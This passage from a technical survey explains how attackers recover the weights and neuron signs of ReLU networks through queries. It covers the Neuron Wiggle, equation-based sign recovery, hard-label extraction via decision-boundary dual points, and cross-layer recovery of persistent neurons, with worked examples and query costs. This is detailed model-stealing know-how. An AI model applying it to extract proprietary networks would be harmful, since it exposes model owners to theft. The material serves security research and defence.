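An attacker could combine measurements from different points by following a neuron's crease, as Rolnick and Körding do, and recovering one weight at each crossing. All the points on the path belong to the same neuron, so the attacker doesn't have to work out which ones to group together. The method works the same way whether the first layer has 40 neurons or 400. In the example with 400, the attacker would have to follow the crease through about 400 crossings for each second-layer neuron without losing it.

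The theory therefore gives no reason to think that width alone hides the weights, as long as the creases cross. Recovery is still hard in practice, and Rolnick and Körding's implementation could not recover even the 10-20-20-1 network. Liu and colleagues' success on eight-layer networks shows that attackers can make up for too few degrees of freedom by combining locations, but those networks had narrow layers, which require far fewer points.

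Signs are harder to combine in this way. The coefficients cⱼ depend on which neurons are active in later layers, so they usually change when the attacker moves to another region. In the second hidden layer of the 100-200-200 network, each new input adds up to 100 equations but also 200 unknown coefficients, and only the 200 signs stay the same. Canales-Martínez and colleagues therefore use a method they call the Neuron Wiggle, which takes a weak indication of a neuron's sign from each of many critical points and chooses the majority sign, instead of solving the combined equations.

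## Recovering signs in wide networks

The 2020 attack tries every combination of signs unless a network's layers shrink quickly. Canales-Martínez and colleagues replaced this search with three polynomial-time methods and chose among them layer by layer.

| Method | Where it works | Queries for a layer of n neurons |
|---|---|---|
| System of equations | layers with at least n degrees of freedom | n + 1 |
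| Neuron Wiggle | most layers, but less reliably as control shrinks | 600n, using 200 critical points per neuron |
| Last-hidden-layer method | the last hidden layer only | 4n + 1 |

The counts leave out the queries that the attacker spends on finding critical points.

The system-of-equations method from the previous section solves for all the neurons' effects on the output at once. It usually works for the first two layers if no layer is wider than the one before it. From the third layer on, each layer has to be about half as wide as the one before. The method fails if it has even one degree of freedom too few.

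### Comparing the two sides of a crease

The Neuron Wiggle finds the sign of one neuron at a time and lets the other neurons move.

1. The attacker takes a critical point of the target neuron and works out which small change at the layer's input would affect that neuron most. With full control, this change is parallel to the neuron's weight vector. With less control, the attacker projects the weight vector onto the space of control.
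2. Using the layers already extracted, the attacker calculates a change Δ in the network's input that produces this change.
3. The attacker queries the critical point x, x + Δ and x − Δ, and compares the sizes of the two output changes. The ReLU blocks the target neuron's contribution on its inactive side, so the side with the larger change is probably the active one.
4. The attacker repeats the test at about 200 critical points of the same neuron and takes the majority vote.

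The first step needs only the signature, because reversing the signature's sign swaps x + Δ and x − Δ but does not change the comparison.

The three-neuron network from the previous section can serve as an example:

f(x) = 2·ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 2) − ReLU(3x₁ − x₂ + 1) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 5).

To find the second neuron's sign, the attacker takes a step equal to its weight vector, (3, −1). This changes the three neurons' inputs by 1, 10 and 4, so when all three are active, they contribute 2, −10 and 4 to the output change. The second neuron's crease is the line x₂ = 3x₁ + 1, and the test's result depends on where along that line the attacker runs it.

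| Part of the crease | Other active neurons | Output change ahead | Output change behind | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ below 0 | third | −6 | −4 | right |
| x₁ between 0 and 2 | first and third | −4 | −6 | wrong |
| x₁ above 2 | first | −8 | −2 | right |

The neuron is active ahead of the crease, so the vote is right when the change ahead is larger in size than the change behind. Most points on the crease give the right vote, so a majority over widely spread critical points would be correct.

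### When a single vote is wrong

Let s be the target neuron's contribution to the output change on its active side, and r the combined contribution of the other active neurons. The output changes by s + r on the active side and by −r on the inactive side. The vote is right if |s + r| > |r|, and squaring both sides gives

s² + 2sr > 0.

This always holds when s and r have the same sign, but when they have opposite signs it holds only if |s| > 2|r|. A vote is therefore wrong when the other neurons change the output in the opposite direction from the target and their combined effect is more than half as large as the target's. In the example, s is −10 and r is 4, 6 or 2 on the three parts of the crease. Only r = 6 gives a wrong vote, because 2 × 6 = 12 is greater than 10.

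In a deep network, r varies between critical points because different neurons in the layer are active and the later layers multiply the neurons' outputs by different coefficients. Canales-Martínez and colleagues rely on this variation to make most votes correct.

The test is easier when the network has several outputs. Then s and r are vectors with one entry per output, the attacker compares the lengths of the two output changes, and the condition becomes |s|² + 2s·r > 0. Two random vectors with ten entries rarely point in nearly opposite directions. If the cosine of the angle between them is −0.3, s only has to be more than 0.6 times as long as r, compared with more than twice as long if they pointed in exactly opposite directions.

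### How the signal weakens with width

Suppose the layer has n neurons and m inputs, the weight vectors are random with length 1, and the attacker has d degrees of freedom. A weight vector's projection onto a random d-dimensional space has a length of about √(d/m). Moving one unit along this projection therefore changes the target neuron's input by about √(d/m). The same movement changes each other neuron's input by about 1/√m, and the changes in all n neurons combine to about √(n/m). The ratio of signal to noise is

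√(d/m) / √(n/m) = √(d/n).

Canales-Martínez and colleagues give this estimate for m = n. (Their explanation lets the attacker choose d of the movement's n signs and leaves the others to chance, which would give d/n. Setting the uncontrolled entries to zero gives √(d/n).)

The table below also converts the ratio, ρ, into votes. This requires the extra assumption that s and r vary between critical points as independent normal variables with mean zero and standard deviations in the ratio ρ. For a network with one output, the chance that a vote is right is then 1/2 + arctan(ρ/2)/π.

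| Neurons per degree of freedom (n/d) | Signal-to-noise ratio √(d/n) | Chance that one vote is right | Votes for a 99% reliable majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 65% | about 57 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 61% | about 110 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 58% | about 220 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 54% | about 860 |

The number of votes needed grows roughly in proportion to n/d, so by this calculation a wide layer would make sign recovery slower but not impossible. The calculation is somewhat pessimistic, because the ReLUs block about half of the noise and having several outputs makes wrong votes rarer. But it also assumes that the votes are independent, so that a neuron with unlucky weights is as likely to get a correct vote as any other.

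Canales-Martínez and colleagues are more cautious, saying the method may not work if any hidden layer is much wider than the smallest hidden layer or the network's input, though they give no threshold. It may also fail in layers with very few neurons, because random vectors in a few dimensions are often nearly parallel, so a movement that strongly affects one neuron also affects others.

### The last hidden layer

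No ReLUs follow the last hidden layer, so the effect c of each of its neurons on the output is the same at every input. As a result, if a neuron's output weight is much smaller than the others', the Neuron Wiggle can vote for the wrong sign at most of that neuron's critical points, and testing more points doesn't help.

For this layer, the attacker can instead write down linear equations for the signs. First, the size and direction of the bend at a critical point of neuron k give its cₖ. Then, for any input x, the attacker calculates eₖ, the value that neuron k receives if its signature has the right sign. The neuron outputs ReLU(eₖ) if the sign is right and ReLU(−eₖ) if it is wrong. Let qₖ be 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. Because ReLU(e) = ReLU(−e) + e, the neuron's output is ReLU(−eₖ) + qₖeₖ in both cases, and

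f(x) − Σ cₖ·ReLU(−eₖ) = Σ qₖcₖeₖ + b,

where b is the output bias. The attacker knows the left side and every cₖeₖ, so each query gives a linear equation for n + 1 unknowns, the n values qₖ and b.

These equations can determine the signs only if the layer is no wider than the one before it. Let y be the output of the previous layer, which has m neurons. Each eₖ is a weighted sum of the m entries of y plus a constant, so the coefficients in every equation, (c₁e₁, …, cₙeₙ, 1), are fixed linear combinations of the m + 1 numbers in (y, 1). At most m + 1 equations are therefore independent, however many inputs the attacker tries. With n + 1 unknowns, a unique solution requires n + 1 ≤ m + 1, or n ≤ m.

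The three-neuron network has n = 3 and m = 2, so there are only three independent equations for its four unknowns. The solutions are q = (1, 1, 1) + t·(1, 3, 7) and b = −28t for every number t. Only t = 0 makes every q either 0 or 1, so the right signs can still be identified here, but only by adding that condition to the equations. An attacker who wants a functionally equivalent network does not need the right signs. Every solution reproduces the function exactly, because the terms qₖcₖeₖ add up to an affine function of y, as in Daniely and Granot's correction.

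With several outputs, the limit is looser. The values qₖ are the same for every output, while the cₖ and the bias differ. Together, k outputs can supply up to k(m + 1) independent equations for n + k unknowns, which is enough when n ≤ km. For a classifier with ten classes and no special relations between its weights, the last hidden layer could be up to ten times as wide as the previous one.

### Tests on two networks

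Canales-Martínez and colleagues tested the methods on one expansive network, with 100 inputs, three hidden layers of 200 neurons and 10 outputs. The Neuron Wiggle took 16 to 19 seconds per neuron on the first two hidden layers, and the last-hidden-layer method took 36 seconds in total on the third. They recovered every sign, including those with nearly tied votes. An exhaustive search would have had to test up to 2^200 sign patterns in each hidden layer.

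This shows that an expansion factor of 2 does not prevent sign recovery, but the conditions were favourable. The weight vectors were random with length 1, and the biases made each neuron active half the time, which closely matches the assumptions behind the √(d/n) estimate. The network was untrained. The third hidden layer was no wider than the second, so the experiment did not test the last-hidden-layer method on an expansive layer. The paper's conclusion describes such networks as much wider than their inputs, but the experiment only covers a factor of 2.

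The CIFAR-10 classifier was a harder test in that its deeper layers have an estimated signal-to-noise ratio of 0.52, compared with 0.71 in the expansive network. The ratio is lower because these layers have about 3.8 neurons per degree of freedom (256 to 68), while the expansive network has about 2.

The system of equations recovered all the signs in the first two layers, and the last-hidden-layer method took about three minutes to recover those in the eighth. The Neuron Wiggle took about 234 seconds per neuron, or almost 17 hours for a layer on one core. Because the neurons can be tested in parallel, Canales-Martínez and colleagues calculate that a 256-core computer could recover all the network's signs in about 30 minutes.

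They also ran the Neuron Wiggle on all eight layers, with 200 critical points per neuron. It got 10 of the 2,048 signs wrong:

| Hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong signs out of 256 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 |

All ten had low confidence, where confidence is the share of votes for the winning sign. Canales-Martínez and colleagues flagged the 10% of neurons with the lowest confidence in each layer, and every error was among them. They expected testing more critical points to correct these errors.

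The vote counts in the seventh layer suggest that the chance of a right vote depends heavily on the neuron. Many neurons had votes of 200 to 0 or close to it, while two neurons with wrongly recovered signs had 105 to 95 and 113 to 87. If every neuron had, say, a 60% chance of a right vote, nearly all would have had between 100 and 140 right votes. For some neurons the chance may be below one half, in which case more votes would make the wrong sign more likely to win.

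These experiments treated the target layer's signatures and all the earlier layers' weights as known, so they don't show that an attacker could extract either network from queries alone.

### Neurons that more votes do not fix

Foerster and colleagues combined the 2020 signature method and the Neuron Wiggle in one program and found that signature recovery had become the slower step. For the second hidden layer of a 100-50-50-1 network trained on random data, signature recovery took 207 seconds and the Neuron Wiggle took 20 seconds. The original sign code needed 845 seconds for the same layer, mostly because of how it called its machine-learning library, so running the two original programs separately made sign recovery look like the slower step.

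Foerster and colleagues also found that confidence stopped improving after about 10 votes, and that for many models the number of correct signs stopped rising after 15 to 25. They cut the number of votes per neuron from 200 to 15, which reduced the 20 seconds to less than 2. For a 784-64-64-1 MNIST network, their changes cut the total extraction time from about 150 to 98 minutes, assuming every layer was extracted without errors.

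The neurons that stayed difficult were close to others in the same layer, meaning that their weight vectors were similar. Foerster and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the weights of two difficult neurons in an MNIST network. The vote gave the right sign with high confidence when they moved a neuron away from its neighbours, and the wrong sign with high confidence when they moved it closer. A change in the input that strongly affects one neuron also affects its close neighbours, so the same neighbours can outweigh it at many critical points, which breaks the assumption that the votes are independent.

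Very wide layers may make such neighbours more common, because adding neurons while the number of inputs stays fixed puts more weight vectors into the same space. Foerster and colleagues saw a related pattern in trained networks, where wrong signs became more common once extra neurons no longer improved accuracy much. They suggest that the extra neurons end up close together. However, their eight-hidden-layer MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, with up to 256 neurons per layer, had at most ten wrong signs in any layer. Excluding the widest MNIST network, the maximum was four.

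Even a few wrong signs block the extraction of the next layer and make the copy much less faithful. In a CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers of 128 neurons, reversing the sign of one neuron in the second layer lowered agreement with the original network's predictions to 94.5%. Reversing five lowered it to between 55% and 68%. Sign errors may also be more common with other activations. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the Neuron Wiggle often gets signs wrong when a network uses the PReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a learned slope instead of blocking them. The target neuron then affects the output on both sides of its crease, so the output changes on the two sides are harder to tell apart.

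Foerster and colleagues proposed but did not implement a search that tries every combination of signs for the low-confidence neurons and attempts to extract the next layer with each. Only the right combination should succeed. Ten such neurons would require up to 2^10, or 1,024, attempts, which can run in parallel but multiply the number of queries. In 4 of the 13 networks they checked, one wrong sign was outside the low-confidence group, so the search would have missed it without another round of votes.

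### Using confident signs to complete the equations

Liu and colleagues avoided this search by combining the Neuron Wiggle with the system of equations. If the Neuron Wiggle has given a confident sign for a neuron, the attacker can calculate whether the neuron is inactive at a given input. An inactive neuron's coefficient must be zero, so the attacker can remove it from the equations. The attacker removes inactive neurons in order of confidence until the remaining coefficients have a unique solution, then solves for them. The solution gives the signs of all the remaining neurons, including those with nearly tied votes.

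In the three-neuron network, suppose the attacker is confident about the first neuron's sign but not about the other two. At the input (0, 0), the first neuron receives −2, so it is inactive and c₁ is zero. The gradient there is (−2, 0), which leaves

c₂(3, −1) + c₃(1, −1) = (−2, 0).

The only solution is c₂ = −1 and c₃ = 1. Neither is zero, so both neurons are active at (0, 0). Their signatures evaluate to 1 and 5 there, both positive, so both already have the right sign. This determines the second neuron's sign without the votes that were wrong on the middle part of its crease.

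The attacker needs an input where enough neurons are inactive. With 68 degrees of freedom and 256 neurons, at least 188 must be inactive. Liu and colleagues report that they easily found such inputs for every network they considered by running random inputs through the extracted layers.

They also obtained more independent equations by using more than one linear region. The unknown coefficients don't depend on which neurons are active in earlier layers, so the attacker can look for an area of input space that contains many creases from earlier layers but none from the target layer or later ones. Each region in this area gives different equations for the same unknowns. In small networks, this often provided enough equations to find all of a layer's signs without voting.

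On an MNIST network with eight hidden layers of eight neurons, the Neuron Wiggle alone found 44 of the 56 signs in layers two to eight, and the combined method found all 56. Liu and colleagues also retested the 3072-input CIFAR-10 classifier, with a limit of one million critical points in total. The Neuron Wiggle alone made 15 errors, and the combined method made none. As in the earlier tests, they assumed that the attacker knew the preceding layers.

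Their full extractions from queries alone confirm that recovering the signatures is the slower step. For the network with eight neurons per layer, the signatures took 1 hour and 43 minutes and the signs took 4 minutes, but finding the signs required about 60% as many queries as finding the signatures.

The combined method can still fail if the Neuron Wiggle gives a wrong sign with high confidence. *Normal Alignment* notes that the attacker may then remove the coefficient of an active neuron, which makes the equations incorrect. Foerster and colleagues' experiment with moved neurons shows how such a high-confidence error can arise.

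Liu and colleagues did not test the method on an expansive layer. Using several linear regions doesn't help with a wide first hidden layer, because every region gives the same equations when there are no earlier layers to vary. In the previous section's example with 100 inputs and 400 first-layer neurons, removing every inactive neuron would still leave about twice as many unknowns as equations. If more hidden layers follow a wide first layer, the attacker would have to rely on the votes alone or find unusual inputs where most neurons are inactive.

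## Extraction from class labels alone

The attacks described so far measure slopes and the sizes of output changes, and a classifier that returns only the winning class reveals neither. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* that the researchers who built the raw-output attacks described label-only access as a defence, then show that it isn't one.

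### Bends in the decision boundary

A classifier's decision boundary is the set of inputs where the label changes. With two classes, this is where the network's single output equals some threshold, and with more classes, it is where the two highest logits are equal. Inside a linear region the outputs are affine, so the boundary is flat. Where the boundary crosses into another linear region, a neuron switches and the boundary usually bends. These bends therefore lie on critical hyperplanes, and an attacker can find them from labels alone.

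The three-neuron network from the sections on signs can serve as a classifier:

f(x) = 2·ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 2) − ReLU(3x₁ − x₂ + 1) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 5).

Suppose the network returns "dog" when f(x) is above 2 and "cat" otherwise. An attacker who moves along the line x₂ = 0 from x₁ = −2 to x₁ = 0 crosses the second neuron's crease at x₁ = −1/3. The output rises from 3 to 4⅔ and then falls to 4, but the label stays "dog", so the attacker doesn't notice the crease. The label changes at (1, 0), but no neuron switches there.

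The decision boundary has two separate parts, made of five straight pieces:

| Part | Piece | Where | Active neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | x₂ = 1/2 | x₁ above 1 | all three |
| Right | x₁ = 1 | x₂ below 1/2 | second and third |
| Left | x₂ = x₁ + 3 | x₁ below −4/3 | third |
| Left | x₁ + x₂ = 1/3 | x₁ between −7/3 and −4/3 | first and third |
| Left | x₁ + 2x₂ = 3 | x₁ below −7/3 | first |

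The right part comes in horizontally from the right, turns at (1, 1/2), and runs straight down. Everything below and to the right of it is "cat". The left part encloses a wedge of "cat" that opens to the left. The wedge has its tip at (−4/3, 5/3) and another turn at (−7/3, 8/3).

Each turn in the decision boundary is a dual point, meaning it also lies on a neuron's critical hyperplane, or crease. The points (1, 1/2) and (−4/3, 5/3) both lie on the first neuron's crease, x₁ + 2x₂ = 2, so the attacker can recover this neuron's signature by drawing a line through them. The point (−7/3, 8/3) lies on the third neuron's crease. The second neuron has no dual points because f is at least 4 everywhere on its crease, so the decision boundary never meets it. The attacker therefore can't locate this crease from turns, even though the neuron is active along the whole right part of the boundary and affects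 its direction.

### The exponential-time predecessor

Chen and colleagues' attack finds points on the decision boundary and recovers the affine function that the network computes in the linear region around each point, rather than looking for bends. Each set of active neurons gives its own affine function, and in a network with n neurons, n + 1 suitably chosen sets determine all the weights. The attack assumes a single-output network whose architecture the attacker knows.

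Multiplying a network's output by a positive constant does not change its labels, so no label-only attack can recover the output's scale. Chen and colleagues therefore count a copy as functionally equivalent if its output is c·f(x) for some fixed c > 0. With several classes, adding the same affine function to every logit also leaves all the labels unchanged.

By their own analysis, the attack on a network with k hidden layers and n neurons needs on the order of d₀·2ⁿ·log(1/ε) queries, where d₀ is the number of inputs and ε is the chosen precision. Carlini and colleagues describe the number of queries as polynomial, which doesn't match this formula. The attack also needs about n·2^(n²+n+k) steps of computation, which is about 17 million for four neurons in two layers and about 5 × 10³⁴ for ten neurons in two layers.

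Chen and colleagues extracted networks with up to 100,000 parameters in several hours on one processor core, including classifiers trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. However, none of their deep networks had more than four hidden neurons, according to Carlini and colleagues, so nearly all the parameters were weights on the inputs.

### Finding and measuring a dual point

In 2025, Carlini and colleagues, a team that shares only Carlini with the 2020 attack, showed how to do the same in polynomial time by using bends. The attacker finds a dual point as follows:

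1. Take two random inputs with different labels and binary-search the segment between them for a point on the decision boundary.
2. Step away from that point in a random direction, then binary-search again to find a second boundary point nearby.
3. Move along the line through these two points. While the boundary stays flat, the line stays on it.
4. When the line leaves the boundary, a neuron has switched, and the place where this happened is the dual point.
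5. Search for the boundary again just beyond the dual point, to get a point on the next flat piece.

In the example, (3, 0) is "cat" and (3, 2) is "dog", and a binary search between them finds the boundary point (3, 1/2). If the second boundary point is (2.5, 1/2), the attacker follows the boundary left to (1, 1/2). Further left, inputs just above and just below the line through these points are both "dog", so the attacker knows the boundary has turned.

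The attacker then finds the direction perpendicular to each piece of the boundary. From a point on the piece, they take a small step α along one input, then search along another input for the step β that returns them to the boundary. The perpendicular direction's coordinate along the first input, divided by its coordinate along the second, is −β/α. On the piece x₁ + x₂ = 1/3, a step of 0.1 along x₁ requires a step of −0.1 along x₂, so the ratio is 1 and the perpendicular direction is (1, 1).

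Repeating this for every input takes one binary search per weight ratio on each side of the bend. With 784 inputs, that is 1,566 binary searches for each dual point. An attacker who can see raw outputs needs about the same number of measurements, but each one takes a single query instead of a whole search.

### From dual points to signatures

With raw outputs, the attacker subtracts the gradients on the two sides of a crease to get the neuron's weights. At (1, 1/2) the gradients are (0, 4) and (−2, 0), and their difference is (2, 4), a multiple of the first neuron's weights (1, 2). Labels give the directions of the two gradients, (0, 1) and (1, 0), but not their lengths, so the attacker knows that the neuron's weight vector is a combination of the two directions but not which combination.

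With two inputs this rules out nothing, but with 3072 inputs it restricts the weight vector to a two-dimensional plane, leaving one unknown ratio instead of 3071. A second dual point of the same first-layer neuron gives another plane, and the weight vector lies where the two planes meet.

Carlini and colleagues describe the same step using the set where the two flat pieces of the boundary meet. This set, which they call the dual space, has d₀ − 2 dimensions and lies entirely in the neuron's critical hyperplane. With three inputs, the dual space is a line and the critical hyperplane is a plane. One line doesn't determine the plane, since the plane could rotate around it, but two different lines in the plane do.

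The attacker can also use this to work out which dual points belong together. Two random lines in three-dimensional space almost never lie in a common plane, so if two dual spaces fit into one hyperplane, they probably come from the same neuron. A neuron in a deeper layer has a bent crease, so its dual spaces from different places usually don't fit into one hyperplane, and the attacker keeps them for later.

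For a deeper layer, the attacker first converts each dual space into the coordinates of that layer's input. Inactive neurons in the previous layer contribute only zeros, so Carlini and colleagues check whether two converted dual spaces jointly span fewer dimensions than the number of previous-layer neurons active at one or both points. If they do, a common hyperplane exists. The number of dual points the attacker needs per neuron grows with the logarithm of the previous layer's width, because each neuron in that previous layer must be active for at least one of the points.

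Because of rounding errors, about one in a million pairs of dual points from different neurons passes the test. The attacker therefore looks for groups in which every pair passes, and also checks triples. A million dual points form about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs. Carlini and colleagues say testing them all would take weeks without optimisation, and later work has found faster ways to group the points.

The pairwise test fails when the first layer is too wide relative to the number of inputs, a limit the 2025 paper doesn't discuss. In the earlier example with 100 inputs and 400 first-layer neurons, the test accepts every pair of dual points, just as any two critical points passed with raw outputs. This happens because two dual spaces span at most 196 dimensions, far fewer than the roughly 300 neurons that are active at one or both points. On the same assumptions, the test becomes useless once the first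 layer has more than about 2.6 neurons per input.

The attacker would again have to test larger groups. A dual point supplies one equation fewer than a critical point measured from raw outputs, so four points give 395 equations. That is enough to detect a wrongly grouped point but four short of the 399 needed for the full signature. By this count, an attacker who sees only labels needs at least five points instead of four, so most of the difficulty in wide networks comes from the width rather than the labels.

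Ito and colleagues checked part of this on a tiny expansive network with 4 inputs, 10 hidden neurons and 3 outputs, trained on the Iris flower dataset. Once they combined enough dual points, the equations reached full rank. This confirms that using several locations can make up for having too few directions at any one of them. They did not show that an attacker could group the points, nor did they extract the network.

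### Signs from the length of the flat pieces

The Neuron Wiggle compares how much the output changes on the two sides of a crease. Carlini and colleagues replace the size of that change with a distance that an attacker can measure from class labels alone.

The attacker starts at a dual point of the target neuron and moves along the decision boundary in both directions, away from the neuron's crease. The target's output changes only on the active side, while the outputs of the other neurons in its layer change on both sides. The inputs to neurons in later layers therefore tend to change faster on the active side, so they reach zero and bend the boundary sooner there. For example, if a later neuron's input is 6 at the dual point and falls by 1.5 per unit of distance on the active side and by 1 on the inactive side, it reaches zero after 4 units on the active side and 6 on the inactive side.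 The attacker counts the shorter distance as a vote that its side is the active one.

The attacker can't learn the sign from bends caused by neurons in earlier layers or by other neurons in the target's layer. The attacker already knows where those creases are, so they can recognise such a bend, measure the boundary's new direction, and keep going until a neuron in a later layer switches. If this fails repeatedly, they discard the dual point. No ReLUs follow the last hidden layer, so for neurons in that layer the attacker measures the distance to the next decision boundary instead.

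As with the Neuron Wiggle, a vote can be wrong. Carlini and colleagues used the true weights of their CIFAR-10 network to measure how often the reasoning holds:

| Hidden layer | Neurons | Change in the layer's outputs, active side relative to inactive side | Dual points where later neurons change faster on the active side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | unlimited (only the target changes) | 100% |
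| 2 | 256 | 1.20 | 96% |
| 3 | 256 | 1.21 | 82% |
| 4 | 64 | 3.2 | 100% |

The figures are averages over neurons. For the worst neuron in the third layer, the share was 59%.

Carlini and colleagues estimate that the ratio in the third column is about √2 whatever the layer's width. That holds when the attacker has as many degrees of freedom as the layer has neurons. With d degrees of freedom and n neurons, the √(d/n) estimate for the Neuron Wiggle gives a ratio of √(1 + d/n). In the second layer, d is about 128 and n is 256, so the ratio would be 1.22, close to the measured 1.20. A first layer with twice as many neurons as inputs would have the same ratio. With four times as many, the ratio would be 1.12, and the attacker would need more votes.

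The attacker needs more votes when each vote is less likely to be right. To be 99% confident, the attacker needs about 10 votes if they all agree, about 100 if 65% agree, and about 1,000 if 55% agree.

### The CIFAR-10 network

Carlini and colleagues tested the method on a network with 3072 inputs, three hidden layers of 256 neurons, a fourth hidden layer of 64 neurons, and 10 outputs. The network has 935,370 parameters and classifies 52% of test images correctly, which is normal for a fully connected ReLU network on this dataset. They recovered the weights, usually to 18 bits of precision or more, and the signs of all 832 hidden neurons. They estimate that the best earlier hard-label attack would have taken 2²⁵⁶ steps.

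No layer of this network is expansive. The paper sets no limit on width and makes the same assumptions about queries, arithmetic and architecture as the raw-output attacks. Its polynomial-time claim therefore formally includes wide networks, but the experiment gives no evidence about them.

The experiment also tested the steps separately, with help from inside the network:

- For each layer, Carlini and colleagues assumed that they had already extracted all the earlier layers perfectly.
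- They calculated the boundary's direction from the true weights instead of by binary search.
- They left the time for grouping the dual points out of the reported running time.
- For the signs, they started from known critical points of each neuron and known boundary directions.

With these shortcuts, recovering the signatures took about 16 hours on a 256-core machine with a GPU, and recovering the signs took about 8.5 hours. The attack collected at least 1,000 votes per neuron in the second and third layers. Thirteen neurons still had a confidence of 75% or less, and a second run with new dual points settled them. Some neurons in the deeper layers were almost never active, so finding the weights on their outputs took millions of dual points, compared with a few thousand in the early layers.

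Carlini and colleagues later added a demonstration that uses only queries. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* explains why this demonstration is easier than it looks. The target is an untrained network with 32 inputs, three hidden layers of 32 neurons and 10 outputs. Its hidden weight vectors are mutually perpendicular, and its biases make each neuron active about half the time. The attacker can find dual points at which every earlier neuron is active. Moving away from such a point on the target neuron's inactive side doesn't affect later layers until an earlier neuron switches, so a single bend in a later layer before that happens determines the sign.

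### Neurons that never switch

A neuron has dual points only where it switches. Carlini and colleagues' claim of polynomial time therefore holds only if an attacker can find such points for every neuron with a reasonable number of queries. Ito and colleagues tested this assumption and found that it fails in deep networks.

An ε-persistent neuron is inactive for at most a fraction ε of random inputs, and an ε-dead neuron is active for at most a fraction ε. The attack starts from pairs of random inputs. If a neuron is active with probability p, the chance that two random inputs put it in different states is 2p(1 − p). A neuron that is inactive on one input in a million therefore changes state in about two pairs in a million. An attacker who can make N queries is unlikely to see an ε-persistent or ε-dead neuron change state if ε is below 1/N.

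Ito and colleagues trained five 20-layer networks with 256 neurons per hidden layer on MNIST and five on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing pictures. Average accuracy was 94.7% on MNIST and 84.8% on Fashion-MNIST. They then gave the networks normally distributed random inputs and looked in each layer for the neuron least likely to be active and the neuron least likely to be inactive. Both probabilities fell exponentially with depth, until in some layers they were too small to measure. Untrained networks showed the same trend.

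They also collected a million dual points and found that the number belonging to each neuron was roughly proportional to 2p(1 − p), so a neuron that switches a thousand times less often yields about a thousand times fewer dual points. Together these results imply that the number of queries needed to find every neuron grows exponentially with depth. The measurements are for random inputs, so a better search might need fewer queries, but the attacker has no way to aim for a crease before finding it. Width doesn't explain this growth, since no layer in these networks is expansive.

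An attacker can safely ignore a dead neuron, because its output is zero and leaving it out changes nothing. A persistent neuron always passes its input on, and every neuron in the next layer may use it. Suppose a next-layer neuron has weights (2, −2, 1) from three neurons, the third of which is persistent. From two dual points, the attacker finds movements along the neuron's crease that change the three outputs by (1, 2, 2) and (1, 3, 4). The weights must give zero for both:

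2·1 − 2·2 + 1·2 = 0 and 2·1 − 2·3 + 1·4 = 0.

Only multiples of (2, −2, 1) satisfy both equations. If the attacker doesn't know the third neuron exists, the movements look like (1, 2) and (1, 3), and no weights other than zero fit. The closest fit of unit length is a multiple of (1, −0.39), whereas the true weights of the first two neurons are a multiple of (1, −1).

More dual points reduce this error but don't remove it. Ito and colleagues prove an upper bound on the angle between the true signature (without the missing weight) and the estimated one. The bound is zero only in special cases, such as when the missing neuron's changes are uncorrelated, on average, with those the remaining weights produce. They see no reason to expect such cases in a trained network.

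To measure the error, they left out one persistent neuron in the ninth layer and tried to recover neurons in the tenth, using 50 dual points per neuron. The error levelled off as they added points, at a level that depended on the layer width d. Measured as 1 minus the cosine of the angle, this level fell roughly in proportion to d^−1.12 on MNIST and d^−1.51 on Fashion-MNIST for widths from 16 to 256. Making the layers four times as wide thus cuts the angle by a factor of between two and three. One missing neuron matters less when there are many others, so wider layers help the attacker slightly here.

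Ito and colleagues conclude that ignoring even one persistent neuron can stop the attack, because the error carries into every later layer. They did not run the full attack to see where it fails. Their calculation favours the attacker in one respect, since they assume the attacker can still group the dual points correctly.

### Recovering a persistent neuron through the next layer

A persistent neuron's input never falls in the flat half of its ReLU, so its output is a linear function of the layer before it. The next layer's creases depend on this function. Ito and colleagues use this dependence to recover the neuron from the next layer's dual points, a method they call cross-layer extraction.

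In the example, suppose that the persistent neuron outputs 3a − b + 4, where a and b are outputs of the layer before. The next-layer neuron receives

2y₁ − 2y₂ + (3a − b + 4) + bias,

where y₁ and y₂ are the outputs of the two recovered neurons. On its crease, this expression is zero. The attacker therefore treats the neuron as having four inputs, y₁, y₂, a and b, and solves for its weights in the usual way. The result is a multiple of (2, −2, 3, −1), and its last two entries are the persistent neuron's signature. The copy includes a neuron without a ReLU that computes 3a − b. Its sign and bias don't matter, because the next layer's weights and bias can compensate for them.

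If a layer has several persistent neurons, the attacker learns only one combination of their weight vectors from each next-layer neuron. If the next layer has at least as many neurons as there are persistent ones, the attacker learns the space that the weight vectors span and can use any linearly independent vectors from it as the weights of the replacement neurons. The original vectors stay unknown as long as the neurons never switch, but the copy does not need them to compute the same function.

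Grouping the dual points is harder than before. Near any one input, y₁ and y₂ are linear functions of a and b, so many different sets of four weights describe the same crease, and the pairwise test accepts every pair. Ito and colleagues test several dual points at once, looking for a vector that gives zero for all movements within the dual spaces but not for movements in general. In networks with 128 or 256 neurons per layer, three dual points were enough to distinguish a correct group from one with a single wrong member. Networks with 64 neurons per layer required four. Starting by testing all possible triples takes time proportional to the cube of the number of dual points. Once a group is confirmed, the attacker can add points to it one at a time.

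The method was tested on MNIST networks whose fourth layer had 1, 2 and 13 persistent neurons, at widths of 64, 128 and 256. It identified the right number of persistent neurons, and the recovered space differed from the true one by an angle of about 10⁻⁸.

The copy is wrong only on inputs where a neuron that the attacker classified as persistent is inactive, or one classified as dead is active. If there are n persistent neurons and m dead ones, this happens on at most a fraction (n + m)ε of inputs. With 13 such neurons and an ε of one in a million, that is at most 13 inputs in a million. An attacker who accepts this small error can therefore avoid the exponential effort needed to recover every weight. Ito and colleagues still describe both their attack and the 2025 one as theoretical, because both assume that the attacker can measure dual points without error.

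### An attack that uses only queries

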